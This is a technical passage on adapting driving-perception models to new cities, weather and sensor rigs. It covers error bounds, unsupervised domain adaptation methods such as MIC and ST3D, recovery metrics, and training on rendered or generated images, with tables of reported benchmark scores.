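For a ResNet18 network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best upper bound on the error was 17.4 per cent, and the measured test error was 5.8 per cent. The labelled data used to bound the surrogate's error and the unlabelled data used to measure disagreement must come from the same distribution. If the labelled images come from summer and the unlabelled ones from winter, the sum of the surrogate's summer error and the winter disagreement does not bound the network's error in either season. *RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021), which obtains a bound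 by mixing randomly labelled data into the training set, has the same restriction.

The inequality can still help after a move, because the disagreement term alone limits how much two models' error rates can differ. Suppose a developer compresses a model that has already passed its tests in the target. If the old and new versions disagree on 50 of 10,000 independent target images, the new version's error rate is at most about 0.7 percentage points higher, with 99 per cent confidence. The developer needs no new labels for this comparison. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models with their compressed versions in the same way, and obtained limits of about 2 per cent for versions stored at 4 bits per weight.

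### From a bound to a safety argument

Aviation began working on arguments of this kind early. EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops systems for autonomous flight, ran two joint projects called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. According to EASA, the second aimed to cover topics left out of the first, develop the idea of "learning assurance" further, and discuss the remaining parts of EASA's plan for trustworthy AI. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) reports that results from both projects contributed to EASA's proposed guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications. One of EASA's use cases is a visual landing guidance system from the projects.

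In landing guidance, the same bound on image errors can allow different kinds of failure. Suppose a system learned from runways in one country and an airline wants to use it in another, in winter. If at most 4.6 per cent of images have an error, the system could briefly lose the runway on most approaches, or it could fail from start to finish on about one approach in 22. The second is more dangerous, and it is plausible if snow covers some runways. The developer would need to count errors per approach, which leaves far fewer independent samples than counting images.

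An average can also hide a high error rate in the condition that matters most. In the snow example, the average of 4.6 per cent is correct, but the vehicle fails on 15 per cent of snowy frames. A safety argument would need a separate figure for the error in snow, and the only evidence for that figure is the 100 snowy frames in the source.

The developer also has to choose which errors to count. Importance weighting and the Hellinger certificate work with any loss that has a fixed maximum. For example, a developer could score a frame as 1 if the detector misses a pedestrian within 30 metres and as 0 otherwise. The critic method applies to classifiers, so it would need to be adapted for a 3D detector.

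Very low limits also require a lot of data. In the critic method, reducing the sampling term to 0.1 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence takes about 11.5 million independent samples from each domain. A developer who calculates several bounds and reports the lowest must also correct for having chosen among them. Breitholtz and Johansson did so by replacing δ with δ/k when they tried k settings.

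Any assumption about the right answers also needs support from the rulebook or target labels. The table uses numbers from the examples above to show what each method could contribute.

| Method | Inputs | Assumption that unlabelled data cannot establish | Sentence it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Labelled source data; frequencies of conditions in the target | Each condition is as difficult in the target as in the source, and the source contains all of them | "If 20% of frames have snow like that in our recordings, we estimate an average error of 4.6%, with a standard error of 0.8 points." |
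| Importance-weighted PAC-Bayes bound | Labelled source data; exact weights; prior and posterior | Right answers are unchanged, and the source covers the target | "With 95% confidence, networks drawn from the posterior have an average target error of at most 10.4%." (if KL is 0) |
| Hellinger certificate | Labelled source data; a radius | The target, including its right answers, lies within the radius | "For a source error of 2.13%, the error is at most 8.1% in any conditions within a distance of 0.1." |
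| Critic (Rosenfeld and Garg) | Labelled source data; unlabelled target data; a trained critic | The right answers depart from the model's by no more than the critic's do | "If the critic is strong enough, the target error is at most 17.4%, with 99% confidence." |
| Disagreement between two versions (Bazinet and colleagues) | Unlabelled target data; both models | None about the right answers, but the images must be an independent sample of the target | "The new version's target error is at most 0.7 points above the old one's, with 99% confidence." |

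## How unsupervised domain adaptation works and how much it recovers

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) retrains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target recordings so that it makes fewer errors in the target domain. The impossibility theorems apply to UDA methods, so no method works for every shift, and developers have to measure how well a method works on their own shift.

Wilson and Cook group UDA methods by technique, such as aligning features, translating images from one domain to the other, or keeping separate normalization statistics for each domain. The methods below use adversarial feature alignment, self-training or test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model while the vehicle is driving.

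### Aligning features with a discriminator

Adversarial feature alignment trains three networks together. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, and a task network predicts labels from these numbers. A discriminator uses the same numbers to estimate D, the probability that the image came from the source domain. In a typical design, each training step has two parts.

1. The discriminator learns to tell the domains apart by lowering its loss, L_D = −log D(source features) − log(1 − D(target features)).
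2. The task network learns from the source labels. The extractor does too, but it also learns to make the discriminator fail, by minimising L_task − w × L_D. The weight w sets how much the alignment counts.

If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two domains, its output D is 0.5 for every image and its loss L_D is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a proxy distance of 0. The vehicle runs only the extractor and the task network.

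Because the discriminator compares the features of the two domains as a whole, alignment can match the wrong classes, especially if class frequencies differ.

The result also depends on training settings. In *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) adapted models from computer-game images (GTA5) to real street images (Cityscapes). They varied two settings for each method and recorded the best and worst mIoU.

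| Method | Type | Settings varied | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEnt | adversarial | training steps, learning rate | 43.7 | 6.9 |
| AdaptSegNet | adversarial | training steps, weight of an extra loss | 42.2 | 10.1 |
| FADA | adversarial | weight of the alignment, scaling of features | 46.8 | 30.0 |
| IAST | adversarial and self-training | share of pixels with pseudo-labels, memory of past thresholds | 50.7 | 43.6 |
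| CBST | self-training | share of pixels with pseudo-labels, its growth | 46.9 | 45.3 |

The adversarial methods' scores varied most, but the comparison is uneven because only AdvEnt's test included a bad learning rate, which can ruin any method. The low scores still matter in practice, since a developer without target labels would not see that a model's score had dropped to 6.9.

### Self-training on images

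Self-training replaces the missing target labels with pseudo-labels. Many methods use two copies of the network, a teacher that produces the pseudo-labels and a student that learns from them.

*MIC* (Hoyer, Dai and colleagues, 2022) extends existing UDA methods by also training the student model to label hidden parts of an image. Its best segmentation results came from combining MIC with HRDA, an earlier self-training method.

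1. The student labels a batch of source images, and the software calculates its error from the human labels.
2. The teacher labels a complete target image. The most likely class for each pixel becomes its pseudo-label.
3. The software calculates a quality weight q, the share of pixels for which the teacher's confidence exceeds 0.968.
4. It divides the target image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels and blanks out about 70 per cent of them at random.
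5. The student labels the whole image, including the blanked squares. The software multiplies its error against the pseudo-labels by q.
6. The software adds this error to the source error and to HRDA's own error on the target, then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total.
7. Each of the teacher's weights becomes 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's.

Hoyer and colleagues repeat this step 40,000 times. The teacher is a running average of past students, and each student's influence halves about every 700 steps. The vehicle needs only the trained network, so MIC doesn't slow down its predictions.

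The masking is essential to MIC. Adding MIC to DAFormer, another self-training method, raised the GTA5-to-Cityscapes score from 68.3 to 70.6. Without the masks, the score fell to 50.6, far below DAFormer alone. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the benefit to context, such as a kerb that distinguishes the pavement from the road. Removing the averaged teacher lowered the score by only 0.7 points, and removing the quality weight lowered it by 1.6.

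### Self-training on lidar

A lidar detector needs pseudo-labels with the right position and size as well as the right class. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) found that class confidence was a poor guide to how well a box fit, so it added an output that predicts the box's IoU with the true box.

1. Train the detector on labelled source scans while randomly stretching and shrinking each labelled object, together with the points inside its box.
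2. Run the detector on every unlabelled target scan.
3. Sort the boxes by predicted IoU. In the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, boxes at 0.6 or above became pseudo-labels. The software excluded boxes between 0.25 and 0.6 from training and treated anything lower as background.
4. Compare the new boxes with those stored from the previous round. Where two match, keep the one with the higher score. Exclude a stored box from training after two rounds without a match, and delete it after three.
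5. Train the detector on the target scans with the stored boxes for two epochs. Rotate and rescale the scans and objects more strongly as training progresses.
6. Return to step 2, for 30 epochs in total.

The middle group in step 3 keeps doubtful boxes from counting as either cars or background. In a version that also used average car sizes from the target, removing this group lowered 3D AP on KITTI from 73.4 to between 68.0 and 70.1. When Yang and colleagues made selection stricter by raising the upper threshold to 0.7, AP fell to 66.2 because too few boxes remained.

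### How a wrong pseudo-label confirms itself

Suppose a developer adapts a segmentation model to a city with many auto-rickshaws, three-wheeled taxis that are absent from the source data. The local labelling rules count them as cars. For 70 per cent of them, the teacher model correctly predicts "car", but with a probability of only 0.6. The other 30 per cent face the camera and look like motorcycles, and the teacher predicts "motorcycle" with a probability of 0.98.

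Many methods train the student only on pixels that the teacher labels with confidence above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.968, every rickshaw that passes is labeled "motorcycle". The teacher labels most rickshaws correctly, but with confidence below the threshold, so the student learns only from the wrong labels. The student becomes more likely to label other rickshaws as motorcycles, and so does the teacher, because its weights follow the student's. More rickshaws then pass the threshold with the wrong label. The training error keeps falling because it measures agreement with the teacher.

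*Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) describes this effect as confirmation bias. Averaging the teacher over time reduces errors that come and go during training, but can't remove an error that every version of the student makes.

MIC's quality weight doesn't prevent the error either, because every pixel in an image gets the same weight. If the teacher is confident about 90 per cent of the pixels, mostly road, sky and buildings, the rickshaw's pixels also get a weight of 0.9. ST3D treats a rickshaw with a predicted IoU of 0.2 as background, so the detector learns to ignore it. The same thing probably happened to pedestrians in the TIER IV experiment with two lidar rigs.

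Cheon and colleagues use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained network that outlines objects without naming them, to extend pseudo-labels beyond the confident pixels. If all the confident pixels within an outline agree on a class, the whole outline gets that class. This and a second addition raised mIoU by 1.3 points when adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes. But on the rickshaw, this rule would spread "motorcycle" from a few confident pixels to the entire vehicle.

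### Measuring the recovery

The gain from adaptation has to be compared with what labels would have achieved:

recovery = (adapted − unadapted) / (target-trained − unadapted)

A recovery of 0 per cent means adaptation did not change the score, and 100 per cent means it matched the reference model trained on target data. A negative value means adaptation lowered the score. In the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, the SECOND-IoU detector scored 27.48 without adaptation, 61.83 after adaptation with ST3D and 73.45 when trained on KITTI. The recovery is (61.83 − 27.48) / (73.45 − 27.48) = 34.35 / 45.97, or 75 per cent.

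The table gives 3D AP scores from 2021 for cars at an IoU of 0.7. Yang and colleagues report a recovery of 59.5 per cent for SECOND-IoU from nuScenes to KITTI, but the figure calculated from their scores is 65 per cent.

| Transfer | Detector | Unadapted | Adapted | Target-trained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | SECOND-IoU | 27.5 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 75% |
| | PV-RCNN | 22.0 | 64.8 | 82.5 | 71% |
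| nuScenes to KITTI | SECOND-IoU | 17.9 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 65% |
| | PV-RCNN | 37.2 | 70.9 | 82.5 | 74% |
| Waymo to Lyft | SECOND-IoU | 54.3 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 34% |
| | PV-RCNN | 58.5 | 60.5 | 71.7 | 15% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | SECOND-IoU | 17.2 | 20.2 | 34.9 | 17% |
| | PV-RCNN | 21.5 | 23.0 | 38.6 | 9% |

Much of the improvement on KITTI came from correcting for differences in car size. The random stretching in step 1 uses no target data, yet by itself it raised the SECOND-IoU score from 27.5 to 54.7, nearly four fifths of ST3D's total gain. Self-training without stretching reached only 34.8. If the detector trained with stretching is taken as the unadapted baseline, the recovery falls from 75 to 38 per cent. Developers comparing recovery figures should therefore check how the unadapted model was trained.

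Yang and colleagues conclude that adapting to a lidar with fewer beams is hard and adapting to one with more is relatively easy. But both of their easy transfers are to KITTI, where cars are much smaller than in the other datasets, so the contrast could be due to car size as much as to beam count. In the transfer from Waymo to Lyft, they note that Lyft follows different labelling rules, which a model can't learn from unlabelled scans.

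The measured recovery also depends on whether errors in height count. In bird's-eye view, where they don't, the recovery from Waymo to KITTI was 93 per cent for SECOND-IoU. It rose to 116 per cent when Yang and colleagues added statistical normalization.

ST3D's table covers only cars, not pedestrians or cyclists. In the TIER IV experiment, which covered five classes, pseudo-labels lowered mAP slightly, a recovery of −12 per cent. That experiment didn't use ST3D, but it resembles a change of vehicle within a fleet more closely than the transfers to KITTI do.

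### From clear to adverse weather

Hoyer and colleagues compared adapted models with one another on the transfer from Cityscapes to ACDC. The table shows IoU for some of the classes that matter most for safety, and mIoU over all 19 classes. It also covers the transfer to Dark Zurich, a set of night images. All the scores date from 2022 or earlier.

| Tested on | Method | Road | Traffic light | Person | Rider | Truck | mIoU |
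|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | MGCDA | 73.4 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 26.1 | 43.2 | 48.7 |
| ACDC | DAFormer | 58.4 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 32.6 | 58.3 | 55.4 |
| ACDC | HRDA | 88.3 | 62.9 | 68.8 | 45.7 | 76.4 | 68.0 |
| ACDC | HRDA with MIC | 90.8 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 49.4 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| Dark Zurich | HRDA | 90.4 | 52.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 75.5 | 55.9 |
| Dark Zurich | HRDA with MIC | 94.8 | 35.5 | 65.2 | 61.7 | 64.2 | 60.2 |

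A model with a higher average score can still do worse on particular classes. On Dark Zurich, MIC raised mIoU by 4.3 points, but the score for traffic lights fell by 17 points and for trucks by 11. On ACDC, DAFormer's mIoU was almost 7 points higher than MGCDA's, but it scored 15 points lower on road and 23 points lower on traffic lights. MGCDA also used clear-weather images of the same places, which may have helped it with parts of the scene that do not move.

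Hoyer and colleagues suggest that MIC may learn misleading context for rare classes, such as trucks in Dark Zurich. The test set has only 151 images, so chance may also have contributed.

The comparison doesn't include the same network without adaptation or trained on the target conditions, so recovery can't be calculated from it. Using another network's figures instead would be misleading. The DeepLabv3+ models of Sakaridis and colleagues averaged 40.7 over the four conditions when trained on clear images and 68.0 when trained on each condition. Measured against those figures, MIC's 70.4 would be a recovery of 109 per cent, but part of that gain comes from MIC's newer network.

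When Hoyer and colleagues masked source images as well as target images, the score for adapting from Cityscapes to ACDC rose from 66.9 to 68.0 on ACDC's validation images, while the score for adapting from the computer game GTA5 to Cityscapes fell from 75.9 to 74.5. They attribute the difference to Cityscapes and ACDC both showing real streets with similar layouts, partly in the same city, which makes context from the source more useful. Source context may help less in adaptation to another country.

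### Starting from large pretrained models

Most methods from 2022 started from networks trained on ImageNet. Newer methods start from vision foundation models such as DINOv2, which learned general features from a much larger set of unlabeled images. These models often lose less accuracy in a new domain, so there is less for adaptation to recover.

*Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of pretrained network matters. The six earlier methods it lists that train on GTA5 without target images scored between 43 and 57 on Cityscapes. A large DINOv2 network, left unchanged, scored 68.1 with only a segmentation head trained on top. The paper's own method reached 71.9 without target images, and 78.2 with the addition of unlabelled Cityscapes images and SAM.

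*VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) reports all three scores needed to calculate how much performance adaptation recovers. Its method also uses a teacher model, pseudo-labels and masked images, and keeps the adapted features close to those of DINOv2.

| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | Unadapted | Adapted | Target-trained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | Cityscapes | 71.8 | 79.8 | 85.0 | 61% |
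| three synthetic datasets | Cityscapes and four other real datasets | 75.9 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 69% |

Some papers instead divide the adapted model's score by the target-trained model's score. Using this ratio, Hoyer and colleagues report that DAFormer with MIC achieves 90.6 per cent of the supervised performance. The unadapted model in the first row above already achieves 84 per cent on the same basis, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much adaptation contributed.

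Adding varied target data can make a model worse in the place a developer cares about. In another experiment, Englert and Dubbelman adapted a model from GTA5 to Cityscapes alone, and it scored 77.1 on Cityscapes. Adapting to all five real datasets instead lowered that score to 73.4 but raised the score on WildDash2, which was not used in training, from 61.3 to 63.0. With three synthetic datasets as the source, the Cityscapes score fell by only 0.7 points. A developer moving to one city may therefore do better with unlabelled recordings from that city than with everything the fleet has collected, unless the source data is varied too.

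Computer-game images differ from real ones more than one city's streets differ from another's. Englert and Dubbelman also trained their network on labelled images from the four other real datasets, without any from Cityscapes. It scored 83.0 on Cityscapes, 2 points below the reference, and they think inconsistent labels explain part of the gap. With a gap this small, an improvement of one point would count as 50 per cent recovery, so the percentage becomes unstable. The result also depends on labels from many places, which a developer with data from a single city would not have.

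Adapting to night images remains harder. From Cityscapes to Dark Zurich, the method with DINOv2 reached 68.7 after adaptation, compared with 60.2 for HRDA with MIC. Englert and Dubbelman's comparison includes no unadapted or target-trained score for this transfer, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adaptation rather than from the better starting point.

### Adapting while driving

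Test-time adaptation needs no recordings from the target in advance. The model receives the current unlabelled frame, and the software adjusts a few of its parameters before the next one. Most methods change only the scale and offset values in the normalization layers, and many do so to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a detection with probability q,

entropy = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

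The entropy is highest at q = 0.5 and falls as q approaches 0 or 1, so reducing it makes the model more certain but not necessarily more accurate. If the model gives a real pedestrian in fog a probability of 0.6, reducing the entropy pushes that probability towards 1. If the probability is 0.4, the same rule pushes it towards 0 and the model misses the pedestrian.

Fang and colleagues add a check based on the vehicle's own movement. Each update has four steps.

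1. The software calculates the entropy of the perception outputs. It also compares the vehicle's current position with the position that the model predicted from the previous frame.
2. It proposes a small parameter change that would reduce both the entropy and the position error.
3. It limits how far each parameter may move from a running average of its earlier values.
4. It repeats the prediction from the previous frame with the new parameters. If the position error is smaller, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old parameters.

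The method changes 0.11 per cent of the parameters on average and takes about 20 milliseconds per update. On recordings with severe artificial fog, noise and similar degradation, it recovered 36.4 per cent of the performance lost on L2 error and 30.0 per cent of that lost on collision rate. It recovered 9.3 per cent of the loss in PDMS, the driving score of another benchmark. These percentages use the score on clean images as the reference instead of the score of a model trained on target data, so they aren't comparable with the recoveries in the earlier tables. The method also closed only part of the gap after the move from Boston to Singapore.

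The position check can miss perception errors. A pedestrian on the pavement usually doesn't affect the vehicle's path, so an update that makes the detector miss that pedestrian can still pass. A human drove the vehicle in the recordings. When a vehicle follows the model's plan instead, its observed position partly results from that plan, so a consistently wrong plan could still match it.

Errors can also build up, because each update starts from the result of the last. Fang and colleagues restored the original parameters after every scene on nuScenes and after every sample on the other benchmark, so their results don't show whether the model would stay stable if it kept adapting over hours of driving through snow.

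## Converting existing data to a new city, season or sensor setup

A developer can use software to make labelled source recordings look as if they came from the target city, season or sensor rig, then train on them with the original human labels. Deleting lidar beams is a simple example. Self-training instead uses real target images, with labels that may be wrong.

Labels can be reused only if they are still correct after the conversion. A 3D box around a parked car stays valid when the camera moves or snow falls, because the car hasn't moved. But if software gives an American street German buildings, the labels for the lanes beside a broken white line still follow the American rule. Changing the images or scans alone can therefore reduce covariate shift, but to address conditional shift the developer also has to change the labels, as statistical normalization does when it resizes cars together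 with their boxes.

### Rendering the view from another rig

Embacher and colleagues converted CamShift's SUV recordings to the lower viewpoint of the subcompact. They used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns a 3D scene from ordinary images. For any point in space and viewing direction, a basic NeRF gives a colour c and an opacity α. To calculate a pixel, the software samples points along the ray through that pixel and adds up their colours:

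pixel colour = Σ T_i × α_i × c_i, where T_i = (1 − α_1) × … × (1 − α_(i−1))

T_i is the share of light that the points in front of point i let through. The formula works for any ray, including rays into a camera that wasn't present when the data was recorded. The conversion has four steps.

1. For each scene, train a network on the images from all six SUV cameras until the rendered pixels closely match the recorded ones.
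2. Render the original SUV views and compare them with the recordings. Continue only if the quality is high enough.
3. Render the scene from the six camera positions on the subcompact.
4. Train the detector on these images with the existing 3D labels.

Moving traffic complicates the first step because each vehicle's position changes between frames. Some networks learn to separate moving objects from the background without labels, but they distorted the vehicles when Embacher and colleagues rendered scenes from the other rig. The team therefore used the labelled 3D boxes to model each road user separately, so this version of the method can't convert unlabelled recordings.

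The next table compares their network with two earlier ones on frames left out of training. PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and SSIM compares local structure. Higher is better for both. LPIPS uses a neural network to compare the images, and its scores closely match human judgement. Lower is better. Each cell gives the score for the original view, then for the new view.

| Network | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Training per scene |
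|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmerNeRF (no box labels) | 27.68 / 24.58 | 0.741 / 0.663 | 0.364 / 0.424 | 2.61 h |
| NeuRAD (uses box labels) | 27.98 / 25.12 | 0.744 / 0.668 | 0.170 / 0.235 | 1.53 h |
| Embacher and colleagues (extends NeuRAD) | 28.37 / 25.48 | 0.753 / 0.678 | 0.162 / 0.224 | 1.49 h |

For the best network, PSNR falls by 2.9 dB between the original and the new view, so the mean squared pixel error nearly doubles. Measuring this drop requires true images from the new viewpoint, which the simulator supplied. A developer with real recordings from one rig can measure image quality only in the original view, where it is higher than in the images that will train the detector.

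At 1.49 hours each, the 700 training scenes would take about 43 days if processed one after another.

### How much each detector recovered

The table gives mAP on the original subcompact images and the recovery relative to the subcompact reference.

| Detector | Trained on SUV images | Trained on converted images | Subcompact reference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 29.7 | 43.1 | 46.1 | 82% |
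| StreamPETR | 17.3 | 44.8 | 52.7 | 78% |
| PETR | 14.9 | 35.1 | 43.6 | 70% |
| BEVFormer-S | 48.8 | 50.6 | 56.6 | 23% |
| BEVFormer | 50.8 | 52.1 | 61.1 | 13% |
| BEVDet | 29.4 | 29.5 | 41.9 | 1% |

Embacher and colleagues correctly report that conversion closed more than half of the average gap, but 95 per cent of the total gain came from three models, DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR. BEVFormer scored higher without conversion than these three did with it, although it also received larger images than PETR and StreamPETR.

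Another of their experiments helps explain the result for BEVDet. They trained each detector on images rendered from the original SUV viewpoint and tested it on the original SUV images, so the viewpoint didn't change. Five detectors lost 4 to 6 points compared with training on original images, but BEVDet lost 20, about as much as it lost from a change of rig. It evidently learned something specific to rendered images. For the two BEVFormer versions, the loss of 4 to 5 points from rendering is more than half of the gap that remained after conversion.

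BEVDet learned some of the new geometry. Its average position error on the subcompact fell from 1.05 to 0.77 m, compared with 0.62 m for the reference. This error is measured only on objects the detector finds, so it can improve while mAP stays the same. Across all six detectors, conversion reduced the extra position error caused by the new rig from 0.34 to 0.09 m.

### What rendering cannot supply

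A renderer has no information about surfaces that the original rig never saw. Suppose a child 1.4 m tall stands 14 m away, behind a car 1.5 m high whose far roof edge is 10 m away. A camera mounted 1.5 m above the road can't see the child. A camera mounted at 2.0 m would see the top 10 cm of the child's head, but the renderer would have to generate those pixels without having data for them. Other frames in the sequence may show what is behind the car, which helps with a wall or a parked bicycle but less with a child who moves between frames.

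Embacher and colleagues converted data only from the SUV to the subcompact. Lower cameras generally see less over other vehicles, so converting from the subcompact to the SUV would probably leave more gaps to fill. Their method can in principle also change the lenses, resolution and number of cameras, but they didn't test this. Converting to a longer lens would require detail that the original camera didn't record.

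Rendered images also get worse as the new camera moves farther from the old one. *WildCity* (2026) rendered street scenes from 1, 3 and 5 m to the side of the recorded path, and the images from every method it compared got worse with distance. In *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (2024), trees, traffic lights and lane markings, all small or thin objects that matter to a driving model, broke into fragments in views far from the recorded ones.

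Dharavath, Mukkamala and colleagues (2026) ran a test with real cameras in *MV2*, filming the same traffic from a car, a scooter and a drone. They trained renderers on one vehicle's images and compared the results with another vehicle's footage. Quality again fell with distance. They point out that most earlier driving benchmarks hold out one frame in every few from a single path, which tests only whether a renderer can fill in views between recorded positions.

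They also kept only 50 of their 200 scenes because the others failed a check on the estimated camera positions. CARLA supplies exact positions, so the CamShift results don't reflect this difficulty.

A company with many vehicle types may not want to convert its data separately for each. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* describes VR-Drive, which renders views from randomly chosen camera positions during training and uses them alongside the originals.

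### Giving Singapore's streets the look of Boston

Simulating a new camera position requires the geometry of the scene. To convert a scene to another city, a method must change its appearance. *CityGen* generates Boston-style images for labelled Singapore scenes using a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step.

The software first projects the lane lines from Singapore's map and the labelled 3D boxes into each camera's view. These outlines guide every step of image generation, so that roads and vehicles stay where the labels place them. A vision-language model describes unlabelled images of Boston, and its descriptions guide the materials, light, plants and buildings in the generated images. The downstream models train first on the generated images and then on the real Singapore images.

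The table gives scores on real images from Boston. NDS is a nuScenes score that combines mAP with errors in position, size and other properties. The reference model trained on all of nuScenes, which includes labelled data from both cities.

| Measure | Singapore only | With *CityGen* | Reference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, mAP | 10.18 | 13.06 | 16.45 | 46% |
| Detection, NDS | 28.05 | 33.95 | 34.82 | 87% |
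| Segmentation, mIoU (threshold 0.40) | 43.47 | 50.84 | 76.01 | 23% |
| Planning, L2 error (m) | 1.045 | 0.984 | 0.871 | 35% |
| Planning, collision rate (%) | 0.442 | 0.350 | 0.373 | 133% |

Three quarters of the segmentation gap remained, although *CityGen* describes the gain as substantially narrowing it. The detector, StreamPETR, reached an mAP of only 16.45 even with labelled data from Boston, against more than 50 on CamShift, so a better-trained detector might gain less. The reference had more than twice as many labelled samples as the Singapore model, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap.

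Some of the improvement came from more varied images rather than from images of Boston specifically. When *CityGen* replaced the Boston descriptions with descriptions of Singapore, mAP still rose to 11.24, which was more than a third of the way to the full gain, but the planning error rose to 1.169 m, worse than with no generated images. Simple image augmentation raised mAP to 11.39 and lowered the collision rate to 0.353 per cent, almost the same rate as with *CityGen*. Another generator, MagicDriveV2, lowered the segmentation score from 43.47 to 38.32.

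Generated images can also reduce the number of labels needed from the source city. With 20 per cent of the labelled Singapore data, the *CityGen* detector scored 11.18, still above the detector trained on all the real data without generated images. The *CityGen* planner had a higher L2 error (1.147 m) than the planner trained on all the real data alone, but a lower collision rate (0.367 per cent).

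The generated streets have Boston's brick and trees but keep Singapore's layout, vehicle sizes and left-hand traffic, so training on them does not expose a model to Boston's road rules. *CityGen* also does not specify which city's recordings were used to train the generator. If they included maps and bounding boxes from Boston, the method relied on target labels after all.

### Synthetic snow and real winters

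*Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of converted seasons, though its task is different: using fixed cameras to detect drones over a city. It took 15 sequences from an existing synthetic dataset with clear or overcast weather and full foliage, and rendered them again in a game engine with autumn leaves or bare trees and with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves. The camera and the drone's path stayed the same, so the labels are exact and each image has a clear-weather counterpart.

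In the synthetic tests, detectors not trained on the new weather lost 8 points of mAP in snow and 6 in fog, at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25. The share of missed drones rose by 16 points in snow and 13 in fog. Rain had a smaller effect, and falling leaves had almost none. The snow scenes have bare trees while their clear counterparts have full foliage, so the results for snow include the effect of the change of season.

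Lenhard and colleagues then added the synthetic weather images to the training data and tested on real recordings from two fixed cameras. The table shows results, in per cent, for a detector designed for cluttered backgrounds, before and after the images were added. mAP is measured at an IoU of 0.5.

| Real recording | mAP | Missed drones | False alarms among detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, summer | 74.3 / 79.4 | 31.3 / 32.6 | 8.3 / 0.4 |
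| Site 1, winter | 82.7 / 83.6 | 20.8 / 16.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Site 2, summer | 90.9 / 90.1 | 7.6 / 6.1 | 1.0 / 0.8 |
| Site 2, winter | 74.9 / 67.5 | 2.5 / 2.8 | 5.4 / 0.6 |

With synthetic winter images in the training data, mAP rose most in summer at the first site and fell in winter at the second. It should have risen most in winter if those images had prepared the detector for real winters. The fall may be chance. When Lenhard and colleagues trained five versions with weather images in place of other synthetic images, the versions' scores on that recording had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, as large as the fall. The seasonal results at the second site also don't separate the effect of winter from that of drone size, because nearly all the drones there were small in the winter images and most were medium-sized in the summer ones.

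On LRDDv1, a public dataset with summer and winter recordings, the addition raised mAP by 10 to 14 points for seven standard detectors, but not for the detector in the table. None of these real tests included much visible rain or falling snow, so the 8-point loss in synthetic snow has not been checked against real recordings. Lenhard and colleagues call for recordings in such weather to test whether the benefit carries over. Their rendering also leaves out drops on the lens and sensor noise.

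### Converted images in the test set

Flaws in converted images matter more in testing than in training. A detector trained on unrealistic generated snow may learn little, but a test on real snow will reveal this. If the test set contains the same unrealistic snow, the flaw directly distorts the score.

In CamShift, BEVDet trained on converted images scored 38.4 on converted test images but only 29.5 on the original subcompact images. A developer who converted a whole dataset and tested on a held-out part of it would have missed this drop. For the other five detectors, the two scores differed by at most 3.5 points.

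The difference can be much larger when a generator creates whole images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers on images from various generators. Training on Stable Diffusion 3.0 images gave 92.6 per cent accuracy on new images from the same generator, but 39.4 per cent on real ones.

Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, used converted images only for testing. They turned daytime driving images from BDD100K into night images and used them to test two detectors trained on real data. They did the same with a classifier that detects whether a wildlife camera photo contains an animal. They scored the detectors by mAP at an IoU of 0.5 and the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall.

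| Task | Training data | Real day | Synthetic night | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Day | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.354 |
| Driving | Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| Wildlife | Day | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| Wildlife | Day and night | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.445 |

Scores on the synthetic images are within 3 points of those on real images and rank the models correctly. A test set with few night images had slightly favoured the models trained only on daytime images. However, the generator needed real night images from the same dataset for training, so the method still requires recording target images, but not labelling them.

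Hashemi and colleagues also propose a check that requires no target labels. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the check measures whether the embeddings of synthetic night images lie closer to those of real night images than the embeddings of daytime images do. To test the check, they swapped the generators. The wildlife generator made the driving scenes look like infrared photographs, and by the check's main measure these were further from real night images than the daytime originals. Yet the detectors scored 0.366 and 0.409 on them, just as close to the real scores as before. So for detection, the check did not predict whether scores on synthetic images would match those on real ones. The first match may also have been partly luck, since images that looked quite different gave nearly the same scores.

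The check can also accept images it should reject. Synthetic rain and snow images passed it, although many showed little more than a darker sky, while the real ones had wet roads, umbrellas and bare trees. Hashemi and colleagues give no detection scores for rain or snow.

### When a generated score predicts a real one

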